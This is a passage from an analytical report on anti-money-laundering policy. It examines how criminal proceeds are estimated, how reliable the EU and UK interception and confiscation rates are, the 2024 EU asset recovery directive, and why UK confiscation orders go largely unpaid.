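Critics can answer that a deterrent effect nobody has measured can excuse any result. Officials can credit better policing if seizures rise and say that criminals have given up if they fall, so neither result is evidence of deterrence. Ferwerda describes the same problem with SARs in his 2018 chapter. A rise in reports could mean that laundering has increased, that better detection is driving launderers away, or that banks are spotting more of an unchanged amount of laundering.

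Levi and Reuter, two of the researchers who did most to set out how the rules might work, largely agree with the critics about the evidence. In 2006, they wrote that how well the system suppresses crime is "entirely a matter of speculation", and they thought large effects implausible on theoretical grounds. In *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?* (2018), they and Haliday still found minimal effort to evaluate whether AML measures achieve their goals, and no credible estimates of most of the harms that the rules are supposed to prevent.

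Ferwerda's attempt at a cost-benefit analysis shows how much of the defence rests on unknown quantities. Using data from EU countries, he estimated annual costs of about €44 million for an imaginary country of 10 million people, excluding lost privacy and inconvenience to honest customers. He could quantify only one benefit, about €0.5 million of confiscated proceeds. He entered the others, including the reduction in crime, as "unknown".

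On those figures, the rules would need to prevent only about €4.40 of harm per inhabitant each year to cover the measured costs. An effect that small could easily go unnoticed in crime statistics. But half of Ferwerda's total comes from a single Dutch estimate of what firms spend. LexisNexis's 2018 figure for American financial firms was $25.3 billion, or about $77 per inhabitant. If that figure is right, the rules would need to prevent much more harm to cover their costs. Even an effect that large might be hard to detect. The official estimate of American drug revenue in 2000 was $70 billion, and Levi and Reuter doubted that anyone could confidently detect a 25% fall in it over five years.

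## How much criminal money there is, and whether anyone can know

Nobody has counted the world's criminal income, so the denominator of every interception rate is an estimate. Researchers start from data such as drug prices, police records or surveys, and fill the gaps with assumptions. Their estimates differ mainly because they make different assumptions.

### Adding up illegal markets

The most direct method is to add up estimates of what customers spend in each illegal market. For drugs, a researcher needs the number of users, the amount each consumes in a year and the price. UNODC describes one such study for the United Kingdom in 2003–04. The researchers put cannabis consumption at about 412 tonnes, worth just over £1 billion at roughly £2.50 a gram. Including amphetamines, ecstasy, powder cocaine, crack and heroin, they put the whole market at £5.3 billion, give or take £1.3 billion.

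The quantities are the least reliable part of these estimates, because they depend heavily on what people admit in surveys. In the United States, the share of people aged 12 and over who reported using drugs in the past year rose from 11.0 percent in 2000 to 14.9 percent in 2002. UNODC attributes most of the rise to changes in the survey, which began paying people $30 to take part. An analyst who multiplied the number of users by their average spending would have found a market a third larger, even if drug purchases had not increased.

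For theft and fraud, researchers usually start from police records and scale them up to account for unreported crimes. In an assessment of Germany that the IMF published in 2010, the assessors multiplied recorded losses by 2.5, which raised the figure for thefts and robberies from €3.6 billion to €9 billion. They justified the multiplier with surveys that had found between 2.6 and 11 times as many victims as recorded crimes, depending on the offence, with an average of 7.7. Some crimes have several victims, which was a reason to choose a lower multiplier, but using 7.7 would have given almost €28 billion.

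Victims' losses also differ from offenders' gains. John Walker, the consultant who later co-wrote UNODC's report, estimated Australian criminal proceeds for 1998 by multiplying the number of crimes by the average cost of each. Homicide, assault and property damage make up 10 to 14 percent of his total of A$11.3 to A$20.9 billion, although they earn offenders almost nothing. When he repeated the estimate for 2003 with new data, his figure for fraud fell from A$6.7–13.8 billion to A$3–3.5 billion. Largely because of that, estimated total proceeds fell from 2.8 percent of Australia's GDP to 1.5 percent. If the police had seized the same share of GDP in both years, the estimated interception rate would have nearly doubled.

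A total built this way also leaves out any market without usable data. The €110 billion a year that Europol used as its denominator came from a study that added up drugs, counterfeit goods, smuggled tobacco, VAT fraud and a few smaller markets, but left out human trafficking, extortion and loan sharking. A later study for the European Commission estimated €139 billion for 2019. It covered a different set of markets, including human trafficking and migrant smuggling, so the higher figure isn't evidence that crime grew by a quarter. Neither total includes corruption or ordinary tax evasion.

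Estimates can differ widely even for a single market. SOS Impresa, an association that Sicilian businesspeople founded to resist mafia extortion, put organised crime's income from drugs in Italy at €60 billion in 2009. Drug researchers had valued the whole Italian drug market at between €6.3 billion and €11.4 billion. UNODC favoured the researchers' estimate, because €60 billion would have been 3.9 percent of Italian GDP, while drug markets in other rich countries were between 0.3 and 0.7 percent of GDP. Replacing the SOS Impresa figure reduced the estimated total income of Italian organised crime from €135 billion to €87 billion.

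### Asking experts and modelling flows

Where there are no prices or records, researchers ask people who might know. For Australia's FIU, Walker asked police officers and other specialists what percentage of the proceeds of each type of crime was laundered. This method is cheap and can fill any gap in the data, but the answers may be little more than guesses. *Are Dark Number Estimates of Crime Feasible and Useful?* (Ferwerda 2023) reviews the objections to it. Only 10 percent of the fraud experts Walker approached replied, and the criminologists Petrus van Duyne and Melvin Soudijn doubt that experts know much about these quantities. Detectives know about the launderers the police caught, and those who escaped may behave quite differently.

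Walker also needed to work out where the money went. He borrowed the gravity model, which economists use to predict trade between countries from their size and the distance between them. The laundering version gives each country a score for its attractiveness to launderers, based on features such as financial expertise, and then divides up the money:

**share of A's money that goes to B = (B's attractiveness ÷ distance from A to B) ÷ the sum of the same ratio for all destinations**

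Suppose criminals in one country have $9 billion to launder and two places to send it. One scores 8 and is 2,000 kilometres away, and the other scores 4 and is 1,000 kilometres away. The ratio of score to distance is the same for both, so each place receives $4.5 billion. If the modeller decides that distance matters more and divides each score by the square of the distance, the nearer place receives $6 billion and the farther one $3 billion.

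The total is $9 billion either way, because a gravity model only distributes money that someone has already estimated by another method. It therefore cannot correct a mistake in the world total. The choice of model matters much more for a single country. *The Amount and Effects of Money Laundering* (Unger, Ferwerda, de Kruijf and colleagues, 2006) used a modified version of Walker's model for the Netherlands, and its estimate depends on how much foreign money the model sends there. UNODC built its own gravity model for cocaine money. It predicted that, of the $53 billion available for laundering in 2009, $26 billion would leave the country where dealers had earned it, and that the Caribbean would have a net inflow of about $6 billion.

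Economists can check a trade model against customs records, but no such records exist for laundered money, so a modeller can only ask experts whether the predicted flows look reasonable. Ferwerda and colleagues published their data and calculations in 2020, which lets others repeat the work, but Ferwerda acknowledges that they still relied on some of the criticised expert judgements.

Other researchers look for traces of criminal money in official statistics. Vito Tanzi, an economist at the IMF, compared the dollars in circulation with the dollars the legal economy seemed to need, and concluded that the American drug trade may have used about $5 billion in cash in 1984. An estimate for 1990 based on drug sales was $97 billion. John Zdanowicz looked for goods traded at abnormal prices, which can be a sign that someone is using a false invoice to move money. He treated the cheapest 5 percent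 and the most expensive 5 percent of transactions as suspicious. UNODC points out that this method flags a tenth of all trade even if every trader is honest.

### Where the world totals come from

FATF made one of the first global estimates soon after it was founded. It put drug sales in the United States and Europe in the late 1980s at $124 billion a year, of which about $85 billion would be available for laundering. It assumed that drugs brought in a quarter of all illegal proceeds, so it multiplied the $85 billion by four to get $340 billion, or 2 percent of world GDP.

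This calculation depends most on the assumption that drugs make up a quarter of criminal income. In the United States in 1990, drugs accounted for 47 percent of criminal income, leaving out tax evasion. With that share, FATF would have found $181 billion, about 1 percent of world GDP. In the Netherlands in 2003, drugs accounted for 12 percent of unlawful earnings, including tax and social security fraud, and that share would have given $685 billion, or 4 percent. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Money laundering in and through Australia, 2004* notes that Walker's 1995 report found more laundered money from fraud than from drugs, contrary to the international consensus.

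The drug figure was uncertain too. According to *Money‐Laundering: Estimates in Fog*, an article on these methods, FATF's approach relied on a questionable assumption that the authorities intercept 10 percent of the drug trade. Under this assumption, an analyst multiplies drug seizures by ten to estimate the size of the market. If the police seize only 5 percent, the market is twice as large as the estimate. Using such an estimate to measure the success of interception is awkward because the estimate itself depends on a guess about interception. Van Duyne told the Department of Justice Canada's *Expert Panel on Emerging Crimes* that a company with accounts as inaccurate as FATF's world totals would soon get a visit from the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud in Britain.

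The most famous figure comes from a February 1998 speech in which Michel Camdessus, then head of the IMF, told FATF's members that 2 to 5 percent of world GDP "would probably be a consensus range" for money laundering. He added that he could not guarantee its accuracy. The IMF published no calculation to support it, though the World Bank has traced it to a 1996 working paper by Tanzi. FATF was already trying to produce a more scientific estimate with the help of the main institutions and experts in the field. Peter Reuter, who worked on the final study, reported that the attempt had failed by 2000 because the data did not exist.

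UNODC estimated that $1.6 trillion was laundered in 2009, or 2.7 percent of world GDP. It converted earlier estimates into shares of GDP, so that it could compare different years and countries, and then pooled them. It used the same method to estimate all criminal proceeds at 3.6 percent of GDP, or $2.1 trillion. Proceeds from transnational organised crime alone, such as trafficking in drugs, people and counterfeit goods, came to about 1.5 percent, or $870 billion. That figure excludes fraud, burglary and protection rackets, which UNODC treated as mainly national.

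UNODC gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.4 percent of GDP for all criminal proceeds (elsewhere, its report gives a range of 2.3 to 5.5 percent). A confidence interval like this mostly reflects how closely the pooled studies agree. Pooling works well when studies make independent errors, because the errors tend to cancel out, but these studies may agree because they borrowed the same assumptions.

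UNODC's own cross-check shows how this can happen. In a sample of rich countries, criminal proceeds averaged 2.5 percent of GDP. UNODC assumed, following FATF's original work, that criminals launder 70 percent of their proceeds, which gave 1.8 percent, below the IMF's range. It then argued that crime is larger relative to the economy in poorer countries. To correct for this, it multiplied by 1.4, a factor drawn from estimates by Raymond Baker, a writer on illicit finance. The result was about 2.5 percent, inside the IMF's range. The argument about poorer countries may well be right, but the agreement with the IMF depends on one number from FATF and another from Baker, so it does little to confirm either estimate.

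### Four British figures

Recent figures for the United Kingdom range from £12 billion to £325 billion a year. The National Crime Agency, which leads British work against organised crime, estimates that crime in the UK generates over £12 billion in cash each year. It also sees a "realistic possibility" that criminals launder over £100 billion a year through the UK or companies registered there, according to *Increasing asset recovery shows investment in tackling dirty money pays off* (Taylor, 2026), written for the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption.

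British intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" as a standard term for a chance of roughly 40 to 50 percent. The agency has therefore not said that the true amount is probably above £100 billion. The Home Office's *Hundreds of new officers to hunt down dirty money networks* (2026), a press release for the government's new strategy, leaves out this qualification and states that the agency "estimates" more than £100 billion.

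On the same day in September 2026, the Home Office published a study of the proceeds of crime in England and Wales in the year to March 2024. The total was at least £21.9 billion. *POCA Advisory Issue 3*, a newsletter by two barristers, lists the main parts as £14.3 billion from drug supply, £2.6 billion from fraud, £1.2 billion from illicit tobacco and £0.9 billion from theft and robbery against individuals (Clare and Clifford, 2026). These seem to be gross revenues. Offenders invested £6 billion to generate £16.5 billion from drugs and other organised crime, leaving £10.5 billion after those costs.

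The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* puts the cost of fraud to society at £14.4 billion for the same year and the same two countries, more than five times the department's estimate of fraudsters' income. The cost can't be used as an estimate of that income because it includes what people spend on guarding against fraud, the wider effects on victims and the resources that go into responding to fraud.

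The largest figure is £325 billion a year. O'Donoghue (2026) reports in *£325bn of 'dirty money' moves through UK annually, study finds* that it combines laundering, corruption, financial crime, illegal trade and tax evasion, and exceeds 10 percent of British GDP.

Dividing the £345.3 million that the authorities received in the year to March 2026 by each figure shows the effect on the interception rate. These rates are rough because the years and territories do not match exactly.

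| Denominator | What it covers | £345.3 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| £12 billion | Criminal cash generated in the UK | 2.9% |
| £21.9 billion | Proceeds of crime in England and Wales | 1.6% |
| £100 billion | Money laundered through the UK or its companies, from crimes anywhere | 0.3% |
| £325 billion | Laundering, corruption, illegal trade and tax evasion | 0.1% |

These figures are compatible. A drug dealer's banknotes can be part of both the £12 billion and the £21.9 billion, while a foreign official's bribes that pass through a British shell company belong only in the larger totals. The £21.9 billion figure is the best of the four for judging how well the police take money from criminals at home, because it is built up from a stated list of crimes. It is still a minimum, so an interception rate calculated from it is probably too high. The £100 billion figure is a poor basis for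 comparing countries, because the same bribe may pass through three financial centres and be counted in the total for each.

### Whether the totals are worth having

Some leading researchers in the field think nobody should try to produce these totals. Reuter wrote in 2013, as quoted by Ferwerda, that "knowing how much money is laundered serves no important policy purpose". He argued that governments adopted the rules to reduce drug dealing, corruption, terrorism and other harms. An agency that had to reduce the volume of laundering would go after whatever money was easiest to find, whether or not that reduced the harm. He also saw no prospect of a method that would produce persuasive numbers. Edwin Kruisbergen, a Dutch criminologist, adds that public research money is limited and better spent on questions researchers can answer.

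Levi, Reuter and Halliday take a similar position. Their 2018 article found no credible estimates of most of the harms that the rules are meant to prevent. In their view, the missing evidence is about what the rules change, and a better estimate of the world's criminal money would not provide it.

Reuter had been slightly less critical of the estimates in 2004. In their book, he and Truman wrote that the available methods gave only an indicative order of magnitude, but that this was useful for confirming that laundering was large enough to deserve attention. That view is consistent with his later one, because a government that knows the amount is in the billions may gain little from learning whether it is 30 billion or 50 billion.

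Ferwerda thinks researchers should keep trying to estimate how much money is laundered. A government with a limited budget needs some idea of how large each problem is, and economists cannot test whether laundering distorts prices or investment without such an estimate. He compares the field with unemployment statistics, which researchers began working on in 1880 but had no widely accepted methods for until the late 1930s. He grants that present estimates are good enough to tell millions from billions but not to test reliably whether AML policy works.

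The comparison with unemployment is encouraging but not very close, because unemployed people have little reason to hide their status from a survey, whereas launderers deliberately hide their money. Better methods may therefore reduce the errors in estimates for drugs and tobacco, where customers will answer questions, much sooner than in estimates for bribery.

Others have looked for an alternative to giving either a doubtful total or none. RUSI's *The Scale of Money Laundering in the UK* (2019), a briefing paper from the London defence and security institute, proposed measuring whatever can be measured and treating the sum as a lower bound. The Joffe Trust's *Measuring the Scale of UK Money Laundering* (2026), a summary of a discussion among experts, notes that RUSI's approach has not caught on and that the total may be impossible to measure. Participants did not expect AI to solve the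 problem yet, because the data are lacking. They suggested tracking things that change with policy, such as the commission that launderers charge or the use of British property by foreign officials. This would be more useful than a total for evaluating the rules, although changes in commissions are hard to interpret.

### How wrong the denominator would have to be

Critics who cite the global interception rate of 0.2 percent need that figure to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. One way to test this is to calculate how small the total amount of criminal money would have to be for the rate to reach 5 percent.

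UNODC used a figure of $3.1 billion for the criminal money intercepted. That would be 5 percent of the total only if criminals laundered $62 billion in 2009, which would make UNODC's estimate of $1.6 trillion about 26 times too high. But UNODC estimated that cocaine alone produced $53 billion available for laundering, which would leave $9 billion for all other crime, including heroin, cannabis, fraud, theft and corruption.

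The cocaine figure comes from the same organisation and could be inflated too, but a separate American government study put drug sales in the United States at $64 billion in 2000. Even if dealers laundered only half of that, the $32 billion from drugs in one country would be more than half of the $62 billion, so a world total that small is very hard to justify.

The numerator may also be wrong, and UNODC's count of seizures was certainly incomplete. The two errors can work together, as the table shows.

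| Money seized worldwide | Laundered money if the rate is 1% | Laundered money if the rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion (UNODC's count) | $310 billion | $62 billion |
| $6 billion | $600 billion | $120 billion |
| $30 billion | $3 trillion | $600 billion |

A rate of 1 percent is possible if the authorities seized several times as much as UNODC counted, or if criminals laundered much less than it estimated. To reach 5 percent, seizures would have to be about ten times UNODC's count and laundering less than half its estimate. Counting only transnational crime, for which UNODC put laundered money at $580 billion, would lower the laundering figure enough, but seizures from burglars and local fraudsters would then have to be excluded too.

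The same estimates are much less useful for tracking progress. The top of UNODC's range for criminal proceeds, 5.5 percent of world GDP, is 2.4 times the bottom. If governments went from taking 1 percent of proceeds to taking 2 percent, the uncertainty in total proceeds would be large enough to hide the increase.

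## What the European Union and the United Kingdom seize and confiscate

Most figures for Europe come from a 2016 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol estimated that from 2010 to 2014, member states froze or seized about €2.4 billion a year and finally confiscated about €1.2 billion. It compared these sums with the roughly €110 billion a year that illicit markets took in, which gives rates of 2.2 percent and 1.1 percent. By this estimate, the EU's confiscation rate is about eleven times the rate Pol calculated for the whole world.

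### How Europol reached 1.1 percent

Europol sent its questions to asset recovery offices, the national units that trace criminal property. Twenty-five of the 28 member states answered, and 21 supplied statistics. Twenty-one offices could value what the authorities had frozen or seized, but only 15 could value what courts had finally confiscated. Even fewer gave confiscation figures for individual years, with ten doing so for 2010 and ten for 2014. One reason for the missing confiscation figures is that courts in many countries do not tell these offices about their final orders.

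Europol therefore calculated a yearly average for each office, dropped the highest and the lowest, and took the mean of the rest. The means were €96.3 million frozen or seized and €38.8 million confiscated. Europol divided them by the average GDP of the responding countries and assumed that the resulting shares of GDP applied to the whole EU.

A total for the EU has to include the country that confiscates most, although dropping the extremes is a sensible way to describe a typical country. In each of the five years, a single office reported more than Europol's estimate for the whole EU. The highest confiscation figure ranged from about €1.5 billion in 2014 to €4 billion in 2013. Europol did not publish a sum of the answers, but its tables give the number of offices, the highest and lowest figures, and the average of the others, so the sum can be calculated.

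| Yearly average, 2010–14 | Europol's estimate for the EU | Sum of what the offices reported |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen or seized | €2.4 billion (2.2%) | €8.1 billion (7.4%) |
| Confiscated | €1.2 billion (1.1%) | €2.6 billion (2.4%) |

The sums in the right-hand column are not necessarily better estimates. Some offices reported everything they were holding instead of what they had taken that year, which could explain the very large figures, especially for frozen assets. But if the largest confiscation figures were yearly amounts, the EU confiscated at least 2.4 percent of the €110 billion, not counting the countries that gave no figure.

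Europol calls its figures conservative. Its range for the average country would put the EU's confiscation rate between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent, but the range is of little use because Europol set it by adding and subtracting a quarter of a standard deviation, an arbitrary width. The rate could be twice as high as Europol estimated if the largest reporter's figures were sound. It would be lower than 1.1 percent if the €110 billion estimate included the crimes it leaves out, such as corruption and extortion.

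### The same figure, ten years later

EU institutions have quoted these rates ever since. The European Commission's *Asset recovery and confiscation* (2020), a report on how member states had applied the previous confiscation law, says about 2 percent is frozen and 1 percent confiscated, and a footnote shows that both are Europol's figures from 2016, rounded. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which made the case for a new law, uses the same percentages and cites the same survey.

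By then the Commission had a newer estimate of organised crime's income, €139 billion for 2019, and published it near the old percentages without recalculating them. Dividing Europol's amounts by €139 billion gives 1.7 percent frozen and 0.9 percent confiscated. These percentages compare assets taken in 2010 to 2014 with income from 2019, so they are not a new measurement either.

Europol's 2023 assessment of financial and economic crime put the assets seized at less than 2 percent of organised crime's yearly proceeds. Others have since applied this figure to confiscated assets. For example, *Economic crime*, a page by Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together, puts the assets confiscated from criminal networks below 2 percent.

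The same figure appeared in a working paper that Cyprus, then holding the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, prepared for a meeting of EU justice ministers in Nicosia in January 2026. According to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*, the paper put organised crime's income at €139 billion or more and the confiscation rate below 2 percent. The Latvian Ministry of Justice wrote in its account of the meeting that states confiscate "around 2%".

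There is no good evidence that the confiscation rate rose from 1 percent to nearly 2, though reading these documents in order might suggest it. The Commission's figures from 2020 and 2022 are clearly repetitions, and the one in the Cypriot paper seems to be another, since Agence Europe mentions no new count behind it. Europol's 2023 figure is the most likely to be new, but it is only an upper limit on seizures, so it cannot show whether courts now confiscate more than they did in 2014.

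A 2014 EU directive required member states to collect statistics on freezing and confiscation and send them to the Commission every year. By 2020, only 11 states had put this requirement into national law, although most of the others sent some data. The Commission found the data too unreliable to compare the results of different national systems for confiscating assets without a conviction. In 2022, it found that 60 percent of asset recovery offices collected no statistics.

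### What the 2024 directive requires

The Commission blamed the low rates partly on how seldom investigators looked for money. Only 11 member states automatically opened a financial investigation alongside every criminal one. In most countries, the asset recovery office could not freeze property itself, even in an urgent cross-border case. One member state sent others 140 requests to trace assets for freezing, and reported that in almost every case the property was already gone.

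The EU adopted a new law in April 2024, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1260 on asset recovery and confiscation* (2024). It changes several stages of the process:

- **Tracing.** Investigators must start looking for assets immediately when a crime is likely to have produced a substantial gain, though a state may limit this duty to organised crime. Asset recovery offices must have direct access to central registers of property, companies and bank accounts.
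- **Freezing.** If assets that an office has traced for another member state are about to disappear, it must be able to secure them for up to seven working days while the authorities obtain a proper order.
- **Confiscation without a conviction.** Courts must be able to confiscate when a prosecution has begun but cannot continue because the suspect is ill, has fled or has died, or in some cases because the time limit for prosecution has expired.
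- **Unexplained wealth.** Where other kinds of confiscation are unavailable, a court must be able to take property that it is satisfied came from the activities of a criminal organisation. It may take into account that the owner's lawful income could not have paid for it.
- **Management.** Each state needs an office to look after frozen property, and must be able to sell goods before the final order if they are losing value quickly or cost too much to store.

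Some of the directive's requirements may change little in practice. Asset recovery offices must answer urgent requests from abroad within eight hours if they have direct access to the information, other urgent requests within three days, and non-urgent ones within seven days. Similar deadlines already existed, and fewer than half of the offices told the Commission that these were being met. Half of the authorities that carry out financial investigations also lacked the staff for their existing work. The directive requires adequate resources for the asset recovery and management offices, but each government decides what is adequate.

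Member states had until 23 November 2026 to put these rules into national law. The directive does not apply to Denmark, according to the European Parliament. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public tally of which states met the deadline. Only eight states told the Commission that they had fully applied the 2014 directive by its deadline in October 2016. The Commission began proceedings against 18 others the following month and had closed 15 of those cases by its 2020 report. If the new directive follows the same pattern, most states will have missed the deadline, but few by a long time.

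The ministers in Nicosia unanimously supported applying the directive quickly. The Commission has set up the network of national offices that the directive calls for (Digital Policy Alert, *Decision (EU) 2026/452 setting up the cooperation network*). The Commission's assessment of how states have carried out the directive is not due until November 2028.

The directive should eventually produce a better numerator for the EU's interception rate. By the end of each year, member states must report the value of the property they froze and confiscated the year before, so the figures for 2027, the first full year after the deadline, are due by the end of 2028. Most of these figures will be valuations made when the authorities froze or confiscated the property, and may differ from what it later sells for. The directive does not require estimates of criminal income, so the denominator will be as uncertain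 as before.

### Record seizures in the Netherlands

Some countries publish their own totals. Dutch prosecutors seized criminal money and goods worth €433 million in 2025, according to NL Times' *Dutch Public Prosecution Service seized record €433 million in criminal assets* (2026). That was a record and the fourth yearly increase in a row, up from more than €360 million in 2023 and nearly €410 million in 2024. These totals cover seizures, not final confiscations.

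The Dutch total is more than four times the average that Europol found for a member state in 2010 to 2014, and equal to 18 percent of its estimate for the whole EU. There is no matching figure for what criminals earned in the Netherlands in 2025. For €433 million to be only 2.2 percent of criminal income, the rate Europol calculated for the EU, Dutch criminals would need to take in almost €20 billion a year. That is about a seventh of estimated criminal income in the entire EU, in a country with about 4 percent of its population. The Dutch share may well be above average because the Netherlands is a major entry point for cocaine, but the country's seizure rate is still probably higher than the EU rate.

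Dutch prosecutors also manage €2.9 billion of seized money and goods, nearly seven times what they seized in 2025. An office that reported its total holdings instead of its yearly seizures could therefore overstate those seizures several times over. This makes the largest answers in Europol's survey hard to interpret.

A European total can also count money from cross-border cases twice if both countries include it, or miss it if each leaves it to the other. In 2025, for example, the authorities seized €18.3 million of cryptocurrency in the Netherlands, and tens of millions of euros more were frozen or seized abroad.

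### What the British authorities take

The United Kingdom publishes more detailed figures than the EU and separates them by stage of the process. In the year to March 2026, the authorities recovered £345.3 million, according to the Home Office's *Summary of latest statistics*. Confiscation orders brought in £150.9 million, and civil forfeiture of cash, bank balances and certain valuables brought in £155.9 million. The remaining £38.5 million came from civil recovery, a High Court procedure that can also be used to recover houses and other property.

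The Home Office also reports that the authorities "denied" criminals £1.1 billion. Of that, £677 million was under restraint orders. The authorities seized or froze the other £376.4 million with a view to forfeiture, about three-quarters of it in bank accounts.

The table compares these sums with two figures from the previous section: the Home Office's minimum estimate of £21.9 billion in criminal proceeds in England and Wales, and the £100 billion that criminals may launder each year through the UK or UK-registered companies.

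| Year to March 2026 | Amount | Share of £21.9 billion | Share of £100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | £1,053.4 million | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Recovered | £345.3 million | 1.6% | 0.35% |
| – by confiscation | £150.9 million | 0.7% | 0.15% |
| – by forfeiture | £155.9 million | 0.7% | 0.16% |
| – by civil recovery | £38.5 million | 0.2% | 0.04% |

The most useful of these rates for crime at home is 1.6 percent, which is the share of gross criminal revenue that the authorities recovered. Subtracting the £6 billion that offenders invested in drugs and other organised crime leaves at most £15.9 billion of profit, of which the authorities recovered about 2.2 percent.

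None of these rates compares like with like. The £21.9 billion is for the year to March 2024, two years before the recoveries. The rate varies moderately with the year chosen for recoveries. It is 1.4 percent using the median of the last six years, £315.4 million, and 1 percent using the £220.1 million recovered in the pandemic year to March 2021. Recoveries have risen by 57 percent since that year, or 29 percent after inflation.

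The 1.6 percent is slightly too high because the recoveries include Northern Ireland, while the £21.9 billion covers only England and Wales. Neither figure includes Scotland. The £100 billion includes the proceeds of crimes committed anywhere in the world, many of which the British police would have little chance of investigating.

The crimes covered also differ. The Home Office's *Proceeds of crime recovered* (2026) lists £80.9 million of forfeitures, just over half the total, under money laundering. That label does not show which crime produced the money or where it took place, so some of the money may come from crimes that the £21.9 billion does not cover. Because of problems with data entry, the forfeiture figures also show the amounts that courts ordered rather than the amounts recovered. The difference is probably small for cash and bank balances, which the authorities have usually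 secured before the court makes its order.

A rough comparison by offence suggests that the authorities recover a larger share of the proceeds of fraud than of drug dealing. Confiscation and forfeiture in drug cases brought in £89.7 million, or 0.6 percent of the £14.3 billion that the Home Office estimates dealers took in. In fraud cases they brought in £73.5 million, or 2.8 percent of an estimated £2.6 billion in proceeds. Even if all the money listed under laundering had come from drugs, the rate for drugs would be only 1.4 percent. The rate for fraud may be overstated, however, because the estimate of proceeds may be too low and some of the money recovered may come from frauds committed abroad.

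The sum denied is a less reliable yearly measure than the sum recovered, because a few large cases can dominate it. The Home Office's *Proceeds of crime denied* (2026) shows restraint orders worth £1.7 billion in the year to March 2022, including a single order worth £1 billion. That order would add more than four percentage points to a rate based on £21.9 billion.

The £1.1 billion also leaves out freezing orders in civil recovery cases. These covered £614.4 million in the year to March 2026, up from £52.2 million the year before. Including them would raise the rate from 4.8 to 7.6 percent, if no property is counted twice. But civil recovery cases can involve wealth from crimes abroad, which does not belong in a rate for England and Wales.

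### Whether Britain does better than the EU

Britain freezes or seizes 4.8 percent, against 2.2 percent in the EU, and recovers 1.6 percent, against 1.1 percent confiscated in the EU. The gap between the recovery and confiscation rates understates Britain's lead, because the British figure is mostly money the state has received, while Europol's is the value of what courts ordered confiscated.

But the EU's figures are more than ten years older, and may be too low if the largest reporter's answers were right. The estimates of criminal income also cover very different mixes of crime. Fraud makes up 56 percent of the EU's newer total of €139 billion, but only 12 percent of the British £21.9 billion. If fraud also made up 56 percent of the British estimate, the total would be about £44 billion, and the share recovered would fall from 1.6 percent to 0.8 percent.

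## Why courts order more than is ever collected

In the year to March 2026, courts in England, Wales and Northern Ireland made confiscation orders worth £367.3 million. According to the *Summary of latest statistics*, the authorities received £150.9 million under confiscation orders that year. Some of it was for orders from earlier years. By the end of March, offenders owed £3.2 billion in England and Wales. This debt is larger than the amount of criminal money that the state has found and failed to take, because nearly half of it is interest and some of the rest may already have been gone when a judge set the order.

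### How a judge sets the sum

The judge starts with the offender's benefit, or what he gained from crime. For some offences, such as drug trafficking, or where there are several offences, the judge may find that he had a criminal lifestyle. The benefit can then include whatever he acquired or spent over the previous six years, and he has to prove the authorities' estimates wrong. The National Audit Office's *Confiscation orders* (2016), a review by the body that audits public spending for Parliament, describes a fraudster who had gained £750,000 from the offence that convicted him. Because of his lifestyle, the court ordered him to pay £12 million. (He sold a London mansion and paid in full.)

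The order equals the offender's full benefit from crime unless he can show that he has less, in which case the judge reduces it to the amount available. If he offers no convincing evidence, the judge should order more than investigators have found, up to the full benefit. Lawyers call the difference between the order and the assets found "hidden assets".

The dealer in the opening example had a benefit of 1,000,000, and the judge ordered him to pay 10,000, the value of his car. If the judge had disbelieved his account of the 230,000 that the police never found and counted it as hidden, the order would have been 240,000. The car would still have sold for 5,000, and the unpaid balance would have accrued interest at 8 percent a year once the deadline passed.

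| | Car only | Car and hidden assets |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Order | 10,000 | 240,000 |
| Paid | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Unpaid part of the order | 5,000 | 235,000 |
| Interest after ten years | 4,000 | 188,000 |
| Debt after ten years | 9,000 | 423,000 |

The state receives the same 5,000 in both cases, but the share of the order it collects falls from 50 percent to 2 percent. The dealer would owe the same amount whether he had buried the 230,000 or lost it in a casino before his arrest.

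The table assumes simple interest, which fits the official accounts. The interest added in the year to March 2026 was £116 million, which was 7.5 percent of the unpaid orders at the start of the year but 4 percent of the total debt including earlier interest.

Serving the extra prison sentence for not paying doesn't cancel the debt or stop interest from building up. Only a court can cancel the debt, for instance when the offender dies.

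### What the accounts show

The year's receipts were 41 percent of the sums ordered, but this is not a collection rate because the receipts include payments on older orders. HM Courts & Tribunals Service's *Trust Statement 2025-26* (2026), the audited accounts for court penalties, gives slightly lower totals of £338 million imposed and £143 million collected. Two exceptionally large orders made up £154 million of the amount imposed, and one of them is under appeal. By the end of the year, the agencies had collected 28 percent of the value of that year's orders. The equivalent figure for the year before, when courts made no orders of that size, was 60 percent.

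HM Courts & Tribunals Service's *Trust Statement 2024-25* (2025) shows that offenders owed £2,882 million, including £1,341 million in interest, and that £207 million of the debt was considered recoverable. Interest runs on every overdue order, whether or not the judge found hidden assets. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption reported matching figures in December 2025, but it described the interest as owed on old orders that targeted hidden assets. In the 2026 accounts, only interest is still owed in about 20,000 of the 33,000 cases with a debt.

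Spotlight on Corruption also misread a line in the accounts. It wrote that only 11 percent of debts below £250,000, worth £35,615, were unrecoverable, and contrasted this with the poor prospects for large debts. The accounts are in thousands of pounds, so the figure is £35.6 million, and it is the amount officials expect to recover. They expect to recover about 10 percent of these smaller debts, against 7 percent of debts above £1 million. Offenders pay small orders much more often than large ones, but once a debt has gone unpaid, its size makes little difference to the share officials expect to recover.

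By March 2026, the debt had grown to £3,193 million, of which an estimated £253 million was recoverable. This accounting estimate is based on past payments and on separate assessments of the largest cases. If collections turned out 25 percent higher than forecast, it would rise by only £14 million.

How much of a debt is recovered depends far more on its age than on its size. HM Courts & Tribunals Service expects to recover 42 percent of debts less than a year old, but under 2 percent of those more than five years old, which make up 82 percent of the total.

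Few figures from abroad show whether Britain's gap is unusual. When the European Commission asked the 27 EU members in 2007 how much they had confiscated, only Britain, Cyprus (€7.4 million) and Hungary (€0.3 million) gave an amount, according to the National Audit Office's *Confiscation orders* (2013). Europol's later survey compared frozen assets with confiscated ones and did not measure how much of the ordered sums offenders paid.

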